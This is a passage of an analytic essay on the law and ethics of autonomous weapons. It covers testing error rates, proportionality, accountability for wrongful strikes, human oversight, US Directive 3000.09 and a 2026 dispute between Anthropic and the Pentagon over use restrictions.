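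The rule on surrender should be stricter for a machine that counts as a vessel than for one that counts as a weapon. If a ship surrenders after a submarine has launched a torpedo at it, Sparrow and Lucas call the ship's destruction a tragedy but not a crime. A submarine crew that fires on a ship that has already clearly surrendered commits a war crime. An armed vehicle that waits at sea for days before attacking is more like the submarine than the torpedo, so Sparrow and Lucas think it would need to recognise surrender for itself. Larger armed vehicles might also have to help survivors, for instance by releasing life rafts.

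The law can demand more of a weapon that has no crew. Attackers must take all feasible precautions to check their targets, and what is feasible depends partly on the danger to the people doing the checking. An uncrewed submarine might therefore have to use active sonar or even surface for a better look, although either could reveal its position. Arkin sees robots' ability to take such risks as an advantage. A navy may be less willing to risk a robot that is expensive or that other ships depend on for protection, and Sparrow and Lucas acknowledge that losing it could indirectly lead to deaths.

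They also consider making the machine consult a human whenever the risk of hitting the wrong target is too high. But estimating that risk may be no easier than identifying the target, and contacting a human from underwater can reveal the submarine's position.

### What the machine has to prove

In the Utah essay, Lucas starts from Precept 4, the duty to choose the means likely to comply most closely with the law. Under Precept 5, the modified Arkin test, a machine may work alongside people or replace them once someone can show that it complies as well as they do "under similar circumstances". Precept 10 requires testers to measure human performance in advance, under the conditions expected for the machine's use, and requires the machine to equal or exceed it.

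In Precept 5, Lucas says that using a machine is morally *required*, not just permitted, when it promises both less risk to the people it replaces and better compliance. This follows from Precept 4 and his rule about sparing soldiers unnecessary risk. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous robotic weapons could reduce civilian casualties* makes a similar argument, but says only that there "may" be a moral imperative. Lucas's wording is a little alarming because it would require an army to use a machine that only *promises* better compliance, even though an army may not use a machine until it has been *shown* to comply. He presumably means that the machine has to pass the test first.

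The test requires an error rate for human soldiers, and it is not obvious how an army would get one. Investigators may count the unlawful shootings that come to light, but they would also need the total number of decisions, including those in which a soldier rightly held fire. They would have to agree on what counts as an error, too.

Suppose an army has solved this problem. In this invented example, its soldiers wrongly choose to attack in 1 of every 1,000 decisions, and testers want 95% confidence that a machine does better. If the machine's true error rate were also 1 in 1,000, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 trials. So the testers need roughly 3,000 trials without an error, or about 4,700 if they allow one.

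The 3,000 trials have to be independent and resemble real combat, so running the same simulated street 3,000 times with slightly different lighting would not count. A machine that errs once in 2,000 decisions is twice as reliable as the soldiers, but it has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. Testers would therefore usually reject a machine that, by Lucas's reasoning, the army may have a duty to use. They can reduce this problem by running more trials and allowing some errors, if they can afford it.

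### When the average misleads

A machine can also beat humans overall and still be worse where mistakes matter most. In another invented example, a fifth of decisions take place in crowds and the rest on open ground. The machine errs in 0.5% of open-ground cases and 8% of crowded ones, while humans err in 2.5% and 5%. For every 1,000 decisions, the results are:

| Setting | Decisions | Machine errors | Human errors |
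|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 800 | 4 | 20 |
| Crowds | 200 | 16 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 30 (3%) |

The machine makes a third fewer errors than the humans in total but 60% more in crowds. If each error in a crowd killed five civilians and each error on open ground killed one, the machine would kill 84 people and the humans 70. Once crowds make up more than 40% of decisions, the machine also makes more errors overall, so an army that tested it in the desert and then sent it into a city could be badly misled.

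It would be sensible to test each setting separately, as Lucas's phrase "under similar circumstances" allows. This machine would then pass on open ground and fail in crowds. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) also agrees that confining such weapons to narrow domains could make it much easier to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. But separate testing requires more trials. With the benchmark from the earlier example, ten settings would need about 30,000 trials without an error. Somebody also has to keep the weapon in the settings where it passed, even as the fighting moves.

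Sparrow's deeper objection is that the comparison with humans relies on a controversial, essentially consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. In their joint article, he and Lucas mention the view that morality demands perfection in avoiding unnecessary killing, so that matching the human error rate would not justify using a machine. They expect that they may disagree about this. The objection seems too strong if it means that any chance of error rules out a weapon, because it would also rule out soldiers. It is more persuasive against an army that knows its machine does worse in crowds but sends it there anyway because it does well on average.

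### Scoring proportionality

Questions of distinction have right answers, even if testers sometimes struggle to find them. A ship, for example, either has surrendered or has not. It is much less clear what a correct answer about proportionality would be. Sharkey describes choosing the weapon that does the least damage to civilians as the easy proportionality problem, and the US military already has software for it. Suppose a strike near a school would kill 200 children with one bomb and 50 with another. Software can pick the second bomb, but it can't settle whether the target is worth the lives of 50 children. Sharkey considers this hard problem a qualitative and subjective judgment that should stay with a commander who can answer for it.

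Lucas is more hopeful. According to the 2016 article, he thinks an important part of machines' promise is their potential to exceed humans' limited ability to judge proportionality. He and Sparrow agree that the calculations may be easier at sea, where fewer civilians and units are involved. But they add that damage to the marine environment is very hard to predict or value, and conclude that even at sea, proportionality remains harder for machines than distinction.

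Precept 10 is hard to meet because it requires a numerical benchmark. An army could show a set of cases to experienced commanders and military lawyers and score the machine by how often it agrees with them. This would at least catch wild answers. But if the experts split evenly over a case, the test could not count either answer as wrong, and if they share a bias, the machine would score well by copying it. More modestly, a commander could decide beforehand how much civilian harm a particular target justifies, and the machine would hold fire if its estimate exceeded that limit. This leaves the hard judgment to the commander, although the limit may be out of date by the time the machine attacks.

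### Machines that learn

Humans wrote every rule in the 2013 design, so they can list what it will do. A machine-learning system learns patterns from examples, and nobody can list every path its behaviour might take. Even for a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, there are more than 10^24,000 possibilities. Testers can try only a sample of them, which is why the statistics above matter so much for this kind of weapon.

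Schieman takes seriously the argument that this may be good enough, because if a machine behaves lawfully, it may not matter whether it has any representation of the law. But he worries that a machine trained on examples of lawful attacks would not learn that it must never target civilians. At best it would learn something very close to that, and because its workings are opaque, nobody could be sure how it differed. He also says that such systems perform badly on cases unlike their training data. AI has become much better at unfamiliar problems since he wrote, which weakens this second objection, but a more capable system can still be opaque.

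In his chapter for UNODA, Arkin describes British research that uses formal verification, a way of proving mathematically that software always has a certain property, to check that an uncrewed aircraft chooses the most ethical plan available to it. Such a proof covers far more situations than testers could try one at a time. But it applies only to what the aircraft does with the information it has, so it would not detect a camera mistaking an ambulance for an armoured vehicle.

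Engineers could combine the methods by letting a learned system identify targets and using handwritten rules to control what the weapon does next. They could then test the rules completely and the identification by sampling. The rules can stop the weapon from entering a forbidden area or firing without an order, but they can't correct the learned system when it misidentifies someone with high confidence.

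Errors by learned systems may also come in clusters. If one soldier mistakes a farmer's tool for a rifle, the next may recognize it, but five hundred drones running the same software are likely to make the same mistake, and an enemy who discovers it can provoke it deliberately. An error rate measured on randomly chosen cases is therefore a poor guide to how often the weapon will fail against such an enemy. Updating the software may fix the fault but can introduce new ones, so the army would have to repeat at least some of its tests before relying on the old result.

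## Keeping people responsible for what the machine does

Even an autonomous weapon that passes every test will sometimes kill the wrong people. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can fairly be blamed when this happens. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine would sometimes choose badly, and the more it decides for itself, the less its decisions can be attributed to them. The officer who sent it did not choose the target and may have been unable to predict the choice. Blaming the machine doesn't help either. Marchant and colleagues report that Peter Asaro doubts anyone could meaningfully punish a robot, because courts punish people partly to rehabilitate and deter them, and neither aim seems to apply to a machine.

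In the Utah essay, Lucas agrees that machines cannot commit war crimes or answer for them, because they have no beliefs, intentions or desires. But he says people and organisations can still be held responsible, because existing regulations and criminal law already cover recklessness and criminal negligence in designing, making or using uncrewed systems. On this view, if a robot kills prisoners, investigators should look for human fault, as they would check whether someone had skipped an inspection if a crane fell on a crowd.

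Lucas's reply works when somebody did skip the inspection, but it doesn't address Sparrow's hard case, in which everyone was careful. In a footnote, Lucas calls Sparrow's objection "largely discredited", but he describes it as the claim that machines cannot be held accountable, which he believes himself. He cites the 2011 article he wrote with Marchant to show that existing law is enough. But that article takes no position on whether Sparrow is right, and it says that responsibility for a robot's misbehaviour needs further investigation.

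Sparrow and Lucas's underlying disagreement is about whether someone must be to blame for every wrongful death in war. People accept that brakes can fail without anyone being at fault, and they expect compensation rather than a trial. Sparrow thinks killing in war is different, while Lucas, in his precepts, treats it more like a brake failure.

### The precepts on responsibility

Precept 6 forbids letting an uncrewed system decide, without human oversight, to attack with lethal force. It also forbids the people in the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) from giving up their accountability for the attack.

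Precept 7, on due care, requires researchers, designers and manufacturers to comply rigorously with Precepts 1 to 5. If they do so in good faith, which includes rigorous testing, their work counts as legally permissible and morally justifiable. Precept 8 applies product liability law to errors that happen despite this care, with full and fair compensation for victims or their families. Precept 9 makes it a crime to develop a system through "culpable ignorance" or in wilful disregard of the precepts, for instance by skipping safety tests or falsifying the results. Lucas wants the guilty tried in their own country or at the International Criminal Court, and he accepts the death penalty in places that have it.

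Under Precept 11, everyone who develops, buys or uses these systems for military purposes must attend a seminar of at least eight hours on the precepts, then sign a copy and file it with the authorities. The signature would make it hard for anyone to plead ignorance. But Lucas also makes people who don't comply criminally liable for any phase of their work, including accidents. A careful engineer who missed the seminar could therefore be prosecuted for a malfunction, while a colleague who attended would owe only compensation for the same malfunction.

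### One wrongful strike, three causes

Suppose an armed uncrewed boat guards a naval base. It mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker and fires, killing six people.

In one version, the cause is a fault that nobody foresaw. The machine had been tested honestly and did better than human crews, but the software mistook the pattern of low sun on wet nets for a rocket launcher. Precept 8 seems to apply, so the families get money and nobody goes to prison. However, it covers only errors that "might reasonably and randomly be expected". The maker may have expected one wrongful attack in 2,000 without knowing what would cause it. Precept 8 covers the accident if that is enough, but if the maker had to expect this particular fault, neither Precept 8 nor Precept 9 covers it.

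Such accidents may become more common. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, points out that older systems such as Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then code, whose behaviour engineers can in principle specify completely. A court can therefore ask the engineers why they missed a fault. But if a system learned from examples, it may be that no reasonable amount of testing would have found the fault.

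The families may not get compensation from the manufacturer, either. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A careful manufacturer could often meet all three conditions. It would be simpler to require the state that used the weapon to pay. Asaro has also called for holding states accountable for the design and use of such systems.

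In another version, the company's test director reported 3,000 trials without an error after deleting a dozen in which the machine fired on fishing boats. This is the easiest case for Lucas. Prosecutors could charge the director with fraud and perhaps with manslaughter, and the officers who relied on the report are probably innocent. But Precept 9 also prescribes war-crimes trials, and soft law cannot create a crime. States would have to change international law, which Lucas wanted to avoid.

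The existing rules of the International Criminal Court also would not fit this case well. They generally require intent and knowledge, but the director probably hoped the weapon would work. Lucas writes of trials for the "willful commission of war crimes", which is hard to reconcile with a precept that also covers ignorance. In addition, the United States has not joined the court.

In the last version, the boat worked as designed. Testers had approved it for open water without civilian traffic, but a commander short of patrol crews put it outside a fishing harbour. Precept 6 keeps the commander accountable, though Lucas specifies no penalty for a reckless commander. His threat of execution for reckless engineers falls under Precept 9, which applies only to research, design and manufacture.

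He presumably relies on military law, which can already punish an officer for an indiscriminate attack. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but that charge would not fit if machines cannot commit crimes, because the boat would have committed none. The court would then have to treat the commander as the attacker and establish what he knew about the boat's limits. The signed form from Precept 11 would be useful evidence of that.

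### What human oversight has to mean

Precept 5 allows, and sometimes requires, replacing a human with a machine once the machine obeys the law at least as reliably as the human. Precept 6 requires human oversight of the decision to kill. Whether an army can follow both precepts depends on what the human overseer does, which Lucas does not specify.

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe several ways to share the decision to fire between a person and a robot. The robot could find a target and wait for a person to decide, or attack unless a person vetoes it. It could also fire by itself and ask for permission only when it expects harm to civilians above a set level.

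If oversight means that a human approves every shot, Precept 6 is clear and strict, but the machine hasn't replaced anyone in the decision to kill. It also isn't an autonomous weapon, because a human still has to act after someone activates it. If oversight means that a human can veto a shot, there is more room for Precept 5, because the machine replaces the person who fires while someone else supervises. But the supervisor needs enough time and information to disagree. If one operator watches twenty drones and each proposes an attack every ten minutes, the operator has 30 seconds per proposal, without a break. Asaro warns that a poorly trained person approving targets from a list under such pressure may be no better than an automaton. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised a similar worry about current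 AI targeting at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

Having the machine request permission only above a damage threshold saves the operator's time, but it relies on the machine's own estimate of the damage. The boat that mistook fishermen for attackers would have estimated no civilian deaths, so it wouldn't have requested permission.

A submarine out of contact can't wait for approval or receive a veto, so a commander has to exercise oversight beforehand, by authorising attacks on a certain type of ship, within a certain area and for a certain number of hours. This is probably the best way to make the two precepts compatible. The commander decides to attack, and the machine chooses the moment and the particular ship, as a crew would have done. To count as real oversight, the limits have to be tight enough for the commander to foresee roughly what the machine will hit. Otherwise Precept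 6 would forbid almost nothing, because launching any weapon would satisfy it.

The precepts could still conflict. Anderson and his co-authors note that a shorter delay between identifying a target and attacking it leaves less time for civilians to come near. If tests showed that waiting for human approval gets more civilians killed than letting the machine fire at once, Precept 5 would favour letting it fire without approval, which Precept 6 would forbid. Lucas doesn't say which precept takes priority.

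The safe harbour in Precept 7 makes this worse because it requires developers to comply with only Precepts 1 to 5. A company could build a weapon with no means of human supervision and claim that it had taken due care. The next sentence protects work that complies with "the above precepts", which might include Precept 6, but a company's lawyers would surely argue for the shorter list. The omission looks like a drafting mistake. Precept 8 refers to due care "as defined in Precept 6", although the definition is in Precept 7, so Lucas may have inserted Precept 6, the rule on oversight, late and forgotten to update the numbers. Changing "1–5" to "1–6" in Precept 7 would correct the omission.

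### Asaro's stricter rule

Lucas credits Precept 6 to Asaro, but Asaro's rule is much stricter. He wants a treaty based on the principle that every use of lethal force requires an informed and considered human decision. He argues that the law of armed conflict obliges combatants both to reach the right result and to think about the lives at stake. He compares this with a court. A program might reach the same verdicts as a good judge, but defendants would lose the chance to put their case to a person who could reconsider how a rule applies to them. In an army, officers can pass authority only to other responsible humans, whom they must then oversee.

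Asaro would leave the decision to fire with a soldier even if a machine made fewer mistakes. If software can recognise civilians better than people can, he would have it advise the soldier. This is a good answer to Precept 5, because an army could gain much of the benefit of better software without letting it fire, at least where there is time for advice.

The comparison with a court is weaker. Enemy soldiers get no hearing before an attack, and an artillery crew may lawfully shell a trench without considering each person in it. Asaro could reply that somebody decided to attack that trench, whereas nobody makes such a decision when a machine searches a wide area for targets over several days. That difference is real, but it depends on the size of the area and the length of the search, so it supports strict limits on both more clearly than it supports an absolute rule.

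Lucas accepts that a machine must not decide entirely alone and that people remain accountable. He does not require a separate human decision for each attack, and he rejects the treaty. It is unclear why he accepts even this much. If oversight matters only because machines make mistakes, the need for it should disappear once a machine proves more reliable without it. If oversight matters for its own sake, Lucas has adopted a moral principle that no engineering benchmark can measure, despite his impatience with moral talk.

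### The American directive

The main American policy on these weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

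It also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask for further input. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before deployment. A substantial change to the software, mission or targets triggers a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming weapons, such as the Phalanx gun.

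The directive also fills a gap in Lucas's scheme. It requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, and it requires commanders to use the weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval. The officer who put the boat beside the harbour would have broken that second rule. But the directive is an internal policy, which the department can change. In a US military monograph, Deveraux (2026) identifies a gap in policy on the use of lethal autonomous weapons and proposes rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

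The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards. The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable, but in a passage about censorship, surveillance and civil liberties, not wrongful strikes. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that he feared a hurried update would weaken testing and human judgment, and asked what would protect American troops and local civilians. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

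### A manufacturer sets its own limits

Lucas expected governments to impose the precepts on manufacturers through contracts, but in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to impose limits on a government. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" clauses into its AI contracts. No treaty or American law bans autonomous weapons as such, so such a clause would override Anthropic's prohibition on autonomous warfare.

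According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept the new terms within three days. Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared its product a significant supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered the product removed within 180 days.

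Anthropic challenged the department's decision in court. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it two to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found ample support for the view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation of the company and gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (petition summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full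 court would probably agree to hear the case.

The government has a serious argument about responsibility. Voters can remove a president but not a company's executives, and a supplier that could change or withdraw its software during a war might endanger troops. The June memorandum turns this argument into general policy by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

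Yet Lucas's precepts also give manufacturers a reason to set limits. He tells engineers to stop until they can meet the standard, so a company that doubts its model can identify lawful targets should refuse to supply it for that purpose. A contractual limit differs from a hidden off switch because the government knows about it before signing and can buy from someone else. If the government insists on deciding every lawful use, it should accept more of the responsibility for the results. If the maker of the patrol boat had forbidden its use near harbours and the navy had struck out the clause, the fishermen's families would have a much stronger claim against the navy than against the maker.
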